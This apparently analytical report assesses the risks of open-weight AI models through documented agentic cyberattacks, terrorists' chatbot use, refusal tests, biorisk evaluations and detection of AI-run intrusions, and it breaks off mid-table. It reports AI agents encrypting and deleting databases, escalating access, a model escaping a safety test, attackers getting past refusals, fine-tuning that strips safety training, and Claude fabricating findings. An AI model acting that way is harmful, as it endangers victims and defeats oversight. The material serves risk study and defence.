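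Dream discovered the attack during routine monitoring, when it found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. Dream says a system like the attackers' takes careful adjustment and more than just running a model. Kevin Surace, the head of the security company TokenCore, says people chose the targets, set the goals and put the framework together. So even if the model was open-weight, someone who downloaded it could not have repeated the attack without doing similar work.

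### Inside Thailand's finance ministry

Another Hermes agent was active in Thailand's Ministry of Finance at about the same time. Between 9 and 13 July, the security firm Hunt.io found 585 files on a server in Hong Kong that its operator had left open to anyone. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that the files included attack code, stolen passwords and some of the agent's logs.

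The operator had configured the agent to run commands, even dangerous ones, without asking for permission. The logs show that the agent looked for ways to gain more control of the ministry's computers and listed files from the permanent secretary's office, including personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io and Diachenko concluded that the operator had got into several ministry systems, but they could not tell how. They found no evidence that any of the listed files had left the network. They alerted the Thai authorities on 15 July, apparently while the break-in was still under way.

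Hunt.io and Diachenko identify the agent framework but not the model, so this case is weaker evidence about open-weight models than knaithe's. The hacker here did get into the network, but the agent may not have made the first break-in, since its logs cover only work inside the network.

The researchers also searched for other servers exposing Hermes output and found 575 files. Many probably came from innocent users, since Hermes is one of the most popular agent frameworks. Still, the search shows how often people leave their agents' output where anyone can read it.

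### Ransomware without a key

The JADEPUFFER attack is the clearest case of an AI agent destroying a victim's data. The cloud security firm Sysdig coined the name for the operator, though news reports often use it for the agent. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole operation.

The agent got into a Langflow server through a flaw that already had a fix, and from there attacked a separate company database. It logged in with an administrator's password, whose source Sysdig never found. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and began deleting entire databases. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Crystal Morin of Sysdig says the agent attacked and destroyed the database in about 30 minutes.

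The victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying, because the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. The ransom note may also have contained the wrong Bitcoin address. The address is the standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model could easily have memorised it. But it also belongs to a working wallet, so Clark can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the operator chose the address.

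*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who thinks the attack was the work of an amateur and objects to accounts that leave out the human in charge. If he is right, this is a small example of AI making a clumsy criminal more destructive. A professional gang has a reason to keep the decryption key, because victims will stop paying if they never get their files back. This operator presumably wanted money but destroyed the data and gained nothing.

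Sysdig has good evidence that the attacker used a language model. The agent wrote long explanations into code that it used only once. When a login failed, it worked out why and wrote a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also followed directions that Sysdig had hidden in ordinary paragraphs on the Langflow server, sometimes in rare languages. An ordinary attack script couldn't have understood those paragraphs. The planted text also suggests that the server was a decoy.

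None of this shows which model the agent used, and Clark had no access to its settings. The agent searched the server for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google services. Clark notes that attackers sometimes run agents on stolen accounts, so the operator could have been using a closed model that way.

Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned to the same server in July with better tools. The new ransomware looked for about 180 types of file, including those used to store AI models. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one of its models would cost a company without backups $75,000 to $500,000, though this server held no models. Sysdig linked the two attacks mainly because both used the same email address for ransom payments.

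### Signs of AI, but no model

Google has described two criminal operations in which there is stronger evidence that AI was used than of which model it was. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computers. The group planned to use it against many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably foiled the attempt, and a fix is now available. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code included an invented severity score, which can be a sign of AI use but doesn't identify the model.

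In the other operation, criminals used a team of agents to steal thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Google's findings came from investigating break-ins, tracking hacking groups and monitoring its own platforms. In one break-in that Google examined, the attacker combined "an AI coding chatbot" with ready-made instructions for agents. That description could fit either an open-weight or a closed model.

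Surveys of state hackers are even vaguer. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that these hackers used AI in more stages of their break-ins than before. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. These findings show that AI is becoming a normal part of hacking, but provide little evidence about whether open-weight models have made hacking worse.

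### The record and its gaps

The best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Case | How the attackers reached the model | Harm | How it came to light | Confidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, 2025 | Through a host, Hugging Face | Unclear | CERT-UA examined the malware | High: the code named a Qwen model |
| PromptLock, 2025 | Ran it locally | None; a university prototype | The researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal | High: gpt-oss-20b |
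| Knaithe | DeepSeek's own service | None by the agent; data stolen from three organisations by hand | The agent exposed its own files | High: logs and settings show DeepSeek |
| TeamT5's three groups | Not reported | Spying; extent not reported | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs | Fairly high for two groups; "likely DeepSeek" for Huapi |
| UNC6508 | Ran it on victims' cloud systems | Stolen computing power; spying | Google's research | Open-weight, but name not reported |
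| Taiwanese government | Unknown | 85 accounts and over 2,500 records | Dream found an online archive | None: model unidentified |
| Thai finance ministry | Unknown | Several systems entered; no evidence that the listed files left | The operator left a server open | None: model unidentified |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | A company's databases destroyed | Sysdig was watching the server | None: model unidentified |

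Tenable's list of attacks and escapes by AI agents has seven incidents. One is a closed model's escape from a safety test, so the total is not a count of attacks by criminals or spies, or of attacks with open-weight models. The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't belong in the table either, because OpenAI's closed models carried it out.

None of the cases in the table meets the definition of a major incident. Nobody is known to have died, no large population lost an essential service, and none of the reported losses comes close to a billion dollars. Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign that used open-weight AI against 395 organisations, far more than in any of these cases, but the number of victims alone doesn't make it a major incident.

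The table is also a poor guide to what today's models can do. Knaithe's session was in May, and the break-ins in Taiwan and Thailand and both JADEPUFFER attacks had happened by late July. Z.ai didn't publish the weights of GLM-5.3 until the end of August. So these cases can't show whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro has made attacks worse. Later incidents could, but only if investigators can identify the model. October's PHP2Shell attack on a European government body, for example, showed signs of AI agents, but those signs don't reveal which model the agents used.

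Researchers learned of the knaithe, Taiwan and Thai cases from files that the attackers had left exposed. These attackers were probably more careless than most, so the record undercounts careful ones. If one operation in 20 (an invented figure) exposed its files, and researchers found every one that did, three discoveries would imply about 60 operations. The real rate could be much higher or lower. Sysdig says it is tracking more than 100 attackers who rely on AI agents, though Clark says most of them do less than JADEPUFFER did.

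Careless attackers may also make the agents look less capable than they are. A skilled operator would have saved the encryption key, and might have given knaithe's agent better targets. But security firms have a commercial reason to publicise dramatic cases. Sysdig, Dream and Google each presented one of these attacks as a first of its kind. Attacks in which an agent achieved nothing probably get much less attention, unless the agent publishes its owner's files.

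A major incident would be hard to miss, since people can see when hospitals close or fuel runs out, but a model's part in it could easily stay hidden. If the thieves who took $6.34 billion from Binance had run an open-weight model on their own computers and left no files behind, the theft would look the same to outsiders as one carried out without a model.

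## What could terrorists gain from an open-weight model?

Terrorists already use AI chatbots to write propaganda and to plan attacks with guns and bombs. In the plots described below, the only product publicly named is ChatGPT, which is closed. Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons could do far more harm, but the evidence that AI would help terrorists with them comes almost entirely from tests. An open-weight model can give a terrorist privacy and answers without refusals, but not materials, practical skill or reliable accomplices. Groups with more money than most of today's have failed because they were short of these.

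### Propaganda and recruitment

Terrorists' use of AI for propaganda is well documented. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, cites studies of jihadist and far-right networks whose members widely use AI to make and spread extremist material.

It is much harder to show that the material works. Researchers can count AI-made posters and videos, but not the recruits who would have stayed at home without them. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article by the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, treats private conversation as a greater concern, because a chatbot may engage seriously with the ideas of a young person drifting towards violence. The article argues that small nudges add up over a long exchange. That is plausible, but young people also radicalise each other in online groups,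 and it would be difficult to separate the two influences in any one case.

Open-weight models are well suited to propaganda, but the open weights probably add little, because human writers and closed models can produce it too. Writing and translating don't require the largest models, so a supporter could run a small one on a laptop, fine-tune it on the group's own texts, and have no account for anyone to close. ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested such models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma-3, with antisemitic requests and with questions that could help someone attack a synagogue, and found their safeguards inadequate. In the marginal-risk calculation, successful propaganda would raise the number of groups that attempt an attack but wouldn't change an attempt's chance of success.

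### Chatbots in violent plots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the truck exploded, slightly injuring seven people. Police found from his electronic records that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had provided only information already public on the internet, along with warnings. A soldier with Livelsberger's training presumably had other ways to find that information.

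In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four other people. The FBI obtained records from an AI chat application it did not name, showing that he had researched how to make a more powerful explosion. The FBI also accused another man of supplying him with bomb-making materials, which a chatbot cannot provide.

The deadliest bombing on the list is the car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed 11 people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The Indian investigators' charge sheet accuses the group's "in-house engineer" of asking ChatGPT how to build explosive rockets and then testing them in forests, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making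 Manual* (2026). But the attack used a car bomb, so his questions about rockets may have contributed nothing to it.

The Canadian cases from 2026 are less clearly terrorism. Court filings after the February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, quoted the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the attacker's plans despite internal warnings. In late August, police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack for ideological reasons. They allege that the teenager used AI in the planning but have not named the product.

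None of these five cases is known to have involved an open-weight model. In the Palm Springs and Montreal cases, the public can't tell whether the model was open-weight because nobody has named the product. Known cases are also likely to overrepresent closed models, because a company that runs a chatbot may keep a copy of the conversation, while someone who runs a model privately can delete the only copy.

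Larger counts have the same limits. ICCT has identified at least 11 terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism, which also covers other regions, lists more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an "operational assistant". These involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, but the number of deaths that AI caused could be far lower. So many people now use chatbots that some attackers would appear in these counts even if the chatbots hadn't helped them.

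The Tumbler Ridge case complicates the arguments both for and against open weights. OpenAI could see the attacker's conversations, which would have been impossible if the attacker had run a model at home. But this saved no one, because the company didn't pass on what it knew. A closed model reduces the risk of violence only if its developer looks for warning signs and acts on them.

### Twenty-seven former members of Boko Haram

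Court cases mostly describe individuals and small cells. For an established armed group, the best evidence comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, some more than once. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactics and secrecy, and to review missions. ICCT adds that jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

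Chatbots did not always give terrorists good advice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI, but weaker evidence that AI made it deadlier, because former members were recalling what they believed had helped. Most of the use they described dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then. The chatbots included DeepSeek, whose weights are public, but the fighters probably used it through the company's own app, as most people do, in which case the published weights made no difference.

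### Would an open-weight model refuse less?

Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily models assist with terrorism by putting harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and grading nearly 2,500 answers. Testers asked each question once and did not challenge refusals. They also used software to search the web for the same information, to judge whether an answer went beyond what a competent person would find.

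About a third of the answers gave real help by that standard. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They were strictest about explosives, refusing roughly 80% of those requests, but complied with about two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Compliance with requests for the same technical content ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the purpose the tester gave. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models fell short of the organisation's own pass mark.

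Open-weight models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two open-weight models whose safety training had already been removed were clearly less safe, complying with 89% and 100% of the testers' requests.

Closed chatbots can also help users plan attacks. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes an earlier test of popular chatbots in which DeepSeek gave advice on choosing a rifle, Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity assisted in all of them.

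Terrorists can also ask more than one chatbot, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that Boko Haram's operatives did. If each model had a 32% chance of giving a useful answer, and the chances were independent, asking five models would produce at least one useful answer 85% of the time. The chances aren't fully independent, because most developers train their models to refuse the same obvious requests. An open-weight model without safeguards therefore helps terrorists most with questions that nearly every other model refuses to answer, and very little with questions like how to scout a building.

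The privacy of an open-weight model may matter more to careful attackers than the quality of its answers, since a chatbot company can report them to the police and a court can obtain the company's records. But most attackers so far seem to have used whatever chatbot was most convenient, without thinking much about the evidence they were leaving.

### Could a terrorist group become a hacking group?

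Evidence is thinnest for cyberattacks. There seems to be no public case of a terrorist group using an AI model to carry out one, and such groups' record of hacking without AI is modest. In 2015 a hacker from Kosovo, Ardit Ferizi, stole the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government staff and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets for physical attacks.

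Terrorists may have avoided attacks such as hacking a power company out of preference as much as lack of ability. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaret and Clarke cite the historian Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and available off the shelf. Hacking a power company has had none of these qualities. The man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, by contrast, had scouted the area with smart glasses, which anyone can buy.

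*Guardrails Under Test* uses the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that terrorists should find an open-weight model without safeguards attractive because it is cheap and simple to use, and leaves no account for a company to monitor. The argument is stronger for small models than for the large ones that are good at hacking, because few people have the hardware to run a large model at home.

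Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded against a small company's simulated network, which suggests that the most exposed victims would be poorly secured organizations whose failure quickly endangers people, such as small hospitals. A terrorist group, like NotPetya's makers, wouldn't need to collect a ransom.

Of the ways terrorists could use open-weight models, cyberattack is the one where the models have advanced furthest and terrorists have shown the least interest. The past record would give little warning if that interest grew, because earlier groups would have had to recruit a skilled hacker to attempt one.

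### OpenAI tries to make gpt-oss dangerous

Biological weapons worry governments because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

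OpenAI researchers first trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing harmful requests. This brought refusals close to zero without making the model noticeably less capable. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3 and several open-weight models from other companies.

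The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below it on the rest. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking version also performed worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below its "High" risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models, and published the weights.

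Wallace and colleagues note that they did not give the other companies' models comparable training, which could have made those models more dangerous. The comparison therefore overstates the extra risk from gpt-oss.

They also checked whether OpenAI's data filter had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Its closed model o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction, did no better on biology than gpt-oss. Halving a dataset is mild filtering, so removing dangerous material completely might still work.

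The conclusion about gpt-oss is out of date, since an attacker in December 2026 can download much stronger models. The method is still useful because it tests what a model could do after an attacker modifies it, while many developers test only the version they release.

### Better than the experts on paper

The American company Reflection compared 13 open-weight models before releasing its own, Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the models' results on four SecureBio tests, with experts' scores as a reference.

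| Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

On the last of these tests, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. The questions are hard. In three of the four tests, a model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. The experts had an advantage in at least two of the tests because they answered only questions in their specialities.

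The only test for chemistry is a weaker one, with 408 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models scored from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 the highest, while random guessing would score about 25%. The test measures background knowledge, much of which is taught in university courses, and leaves out material judged too sensitive to publish.

Most of these models also answer questions they arguably shouldn't. Reflection gave them 398 high-risk biology requests. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%. The other ten models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, refused at most 36%.

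GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model's abilities in both fields were only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

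GLM-5.2 does refuse some biology questions, although SaferAI recorded no refusals. It refused some of Reflection's high-risk requests, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. Dual-use tasks look like ordinary research, so a model that refused all of them would be useless to biologists.

### Models that read genes

Scientists also use biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of text. A language model might explain how a virus works, while a biological model can predict how changing the virus's genes would affect it. Several of the best biological models are open-weight, and a few developers have tried to make theirs safer by leaving certain viruses out of the training data.

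Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested that precaution on Evo 2, whose developers had excluded from its training data the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The team fine-tuned the model on public data, then used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well it could predict the sequences of viruses it had not seen.

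When the unseen virus was closely related to those in the new data, Evo 2 learned to predict its sequence as well as it predicted the harmless sequences it had originally trained on. This took less than an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs a few dollars to rent. The extra training helped much less when the virus was more distantly related. In one experiment, predictions improved by about 20% after far more training, and in another they did not improve significantly.

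The researchers also tested how well the model could predict the effects of mutations by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements. They used a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Fine-tuning for 29 hours on the same kind of chip raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for an older model trained without any filter. They could also recover some relevant knowledge from Evo 2 without fine-tuning it.

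The filter was therefore easy to undo. But a correlation of 0.164 is weak, and the unfiltered model's was not much better, so there was little capability for the filter to remove. To use a better prediction, an attacker would also have to know what to ask the model, then make and test the virus. At present, these models are more useful to a trained scientist with a laboratory than to a terrorist without one.

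### Novices with a chatbot and a laboratory

A high test score shows that a model can answer questions that someone has already written. A novice using a model in a laboratory must also notice when something has gone wrong, describe the problem accurately and carry out the answer by hand. Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps novices do this by giving some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet.

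Language models help novices a lot with biology tasks that can be done at a computer. In a 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on security-relevant tasks of this kind as novices with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than novices using them did, so the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

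A trial in a real laboratory found little benefit from AI. The research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the leading models of mid-2025 or only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps of virus research. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial gives no sign that AI helped anyone finish.

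It doesn't show that AI was useless either. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot.

Reflection ran a smaller experiment with current open-weight models. It gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

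The company concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The experiment can't support such a firm conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without AI. The risk also depends more on the most successful novices than on the average one. If one user in ten can produce a much better plan than the others, a terrorist group with ten volunteers may need only that person. With a sample this small, the true share of such users could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

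### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, university-trained scientists, its own laboratories and hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but no one is known to have died as a result. Its chemical attacks did kill people, first in Matsumoto in June 1994 and then on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where it killed 13 and injured thousands.

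The cult's scientists tried to make biological weapons with unsuitable microbes, had trouble producing them properly and could not get their equipment to spread them effectively. They were educated, but education does not replace years of practice with a particular organism. Much of what people learn through practice is tacit knowledge, which is seldom written down, such as how a healthy sample should look.

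The way the cult was run made this worse. Its leader chose people for loyalty, and secrecy prevented them from asking outside specialists why an experiment had failed. Even the chemical programme, which produced a usable weapon, had accidents and made an impure product. Members rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid, and it would probably have killed many more people if they had had more time.

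An AI model would have helped with some of these problems. The scientists might have learned from it that their microbes were unsuitable, and they could have used it to find possible reasons for a failed batch without confiding in an outsider. With an open-weight model in their own laboratory, they could have asked in complete secrecy. But the model couldn't have obtained better microbes, repaired the equipment or persuaded the leader to wait. A group today would face obstacles that the cult did not, such as the checks many companies now make on DNA orders.

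Chemical weapons need more attention than they get in tests of AI models. The cult's chemical attack succeeded despite poor work, which suggests that a group could carry one out with less skill than a biological attack would require. The group would still have to obtain and handle dangerous materials without killing its own members or alerting the police. Chemical agents also don't spread from person to person, so the worst outcome is less severe than that of a biological attack.

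### Can newer models supply the missing skill?

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had no adviser who could answer questions at any hour. Alexe (2026) argues in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that chatbots can now shorten the path from intention to a workable plot. She cites a *New York Times* report in which public chatbots gave biosecurity experts detailed suggestions for obtaining, assembling and releasing pathogens.

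Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so their results overstate what a novice would get. But the evidence on novices is limited too, because Active Site's volunteers used models from mid-2025, and both open-weight and closed models have improved a great deal since then. Models are also getting better at using images. If a novice can photograph a failed experiment and ask what happened, the model may identify a problem the novice wouldn't have known to mention. It could then supply some of the tacit knowledge that textbooks lack, though the novice would still need the manual skill to do the work.

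A model that improved only a group's planning could still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan, a 2% chance of carrying out the laboratory work and a 20% chance of spreading the result. Its overall chance of success is 0.04%. A model that raises the first figure to 90% without changing the others raises the overall chance to 0.36%, nine times as high. With 100 such groups, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.04 to 0.36.

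Those numbers may not hold for real groups. The 2% could be much closer to zero for people with no training, in which case better planning would hardly matter, or it could rise as models get better at guiding laboratory work. Juelich, the Cambridge researcher, found that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members told her that the group had once considered weapons capable of mass casualties. Trials in real laboratories with current models would do more to settle the question than more exam scores, and Reflection has begun such trials for its more capable models.

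## How would anyone notice that an open-weight model was involved?

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which went after roughly 30 targets and got into a handful. Anthropic could detect the campaign because Claude is a closed model. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, some victims might have noticed an intruder, but probably nobody would have known that an AI model was doing most of the work or that the attacks were part of one campaign.

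### What Anthropic saw

Everything the hackers asked Claude to do passed through Anthropic's computers. At the busiest times, the company saw thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than a person can work. Claude also read far more than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a human. Anthropic estimated from these patterns that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as new discoveries.

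Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an account of a congressional hearing in December 2025, gives the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic's own report supports only several per second, which ordinary hacking scripts easily exceed.

The hackers got past Claude's refusals at the start, but Anthropic eventually detected them from their sustained activity. According to Lee, this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims.

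Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of misuse: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. If attackers run an open-weight model privately, its developer can rely only on the last two, and both depend on someone else having noticed something.

Lee is only partly right that the victims could not see the opening stages of the campaign because these took place inside Anthropic's systems. Researching a flaw and writing an exploit leave no trace on a victim's network, but that was just as true when human hackers did the work on their own laptops. Scanning a company's servers sends traffic to the company, and Claude did a lot of scanning. An attacker who uses a private model therefore hides the attack from the developer, but victims can still see about as much of it as before.

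The developer of a hosted model can see a lot of misuse that victims can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, which happens before an attack reaches anyone. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move through a network after breaking in. If people use open-weight models in the same way, most of that use will happen away from victims' computers.

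Closed developers also miss misuse or fail to act on it, as in the case of the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who, for roughly three weeks, used an access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run for 11 months on an Anthropic channel that about 50,000 people could access. Nobody can say what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because its counts include only the cases it found.

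### Hosts and cloud companies

A host that sells access to an open-weight model can see as much as Anthropic did if it keeps and examines the requests. Some hosts advertise that they keep nothing. Hospitals have good reason to choose such a host, but an investigator would find little more than billing records there.

A cloud company that rents out whole machines doesn't ordinarily see the requests sent to a model running on them, but it knows which machines the customer rented and for how long. Long use of expensive AI chips suggests that the customer is running or training a model, as thousands of innocent customers do. There seem to be no public figures for how much misuse hosts or cloud companies detect, or how often they suspect the wrong customer.

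A single attack can also use models from several companies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study of detection for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite hackers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government, and a campaign in which attackers used DeepSeek for simpler reconnaissance and Claude for the harder work. Each company sees only its own part of the attack, which may look harmless. The researchers propose an international exchange where AI and cloud companies would share the signals they see. The exchange could connect activity that passes through the companies' services, but it would receive no signals from an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine.

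### The victim's network

Organisations already run software that looks for intruders, and it can catch AI agents. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos discusses the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models. He calls the attack "loud" and notes that existing detection tools caught it. He thinks the same signals reveal both human and AI intruders. However, this is only one case, and the models had been set a test of hacking ability that gave them no particular reason to avoid detection.

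That is reassuring for a defender, who mainly wants the intruder out, but it doesn't help anyone trying to measure AI's role, because the same alarm goes off for humans and AI agents.

Speed is the most obvious clue. Lee cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2023 took 79 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to another. An automated testing product took full control of a network in about 60 seconds. But criminals have used fast scripts for decades, so speed shows that an attack was automated, not that it involved a language model.

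Attacking many targets at once is another clue, but each victim sees only the attack on itself. Someone has to compare records from several organisations to notice the pattern. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the existing bodies for sharing such information mostly operate within one industry or country.

Mistakes may be more revealing. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of small language models as hacking agents, found that the agents ran into dead ends, repeated similar commands and kept trying things that had been blocked, all of which appeared in the activity logs. The researchers didn't test any security product, so the study gives no detection rate, and a human beginner might make the same mistakes. Better models will presumably make fewer of them. A script can't easily produce a sensible response to the unexpected, such as the JADEPUFFER agent's quick correction after a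 failed login.

Even a security team that spots these signs may have nowhere to record them. Most teams describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 actions in their data into its categories, but found no category for an AI agent that chooses its own next step. Reports of an attack by a person and an attack by an agent can therefore look identical if both used the same techniques.

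How much such monitoring catches depends on how many false alarms defenders can tolerate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares several methods on simulated company logs. Signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, found 73% of the cases but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found nothing and the best method found 49%. These figures are for suspicious activity in general, and identifying which of it involves AI is harder still.

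Defenders can use AI to sort the alarms. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent correctly recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. Human analysts typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, according to the study. If the agent did as well on the simulated company's 4,640 daily false alarms, someone would still have to check more than 1,200 of them.

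### Why most alerts could be wrong

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 intrusions is run by AI, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 intrusions, 100 are AI-run and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. The share of its alerts that are right is:

*95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7%*

About nine in every hundred alerts are correct, even though the detector sounds excellent. That share depends on how common AI-run intrusions are and on the detector's false-alarm rate.

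| Share of intrusions run by AI | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
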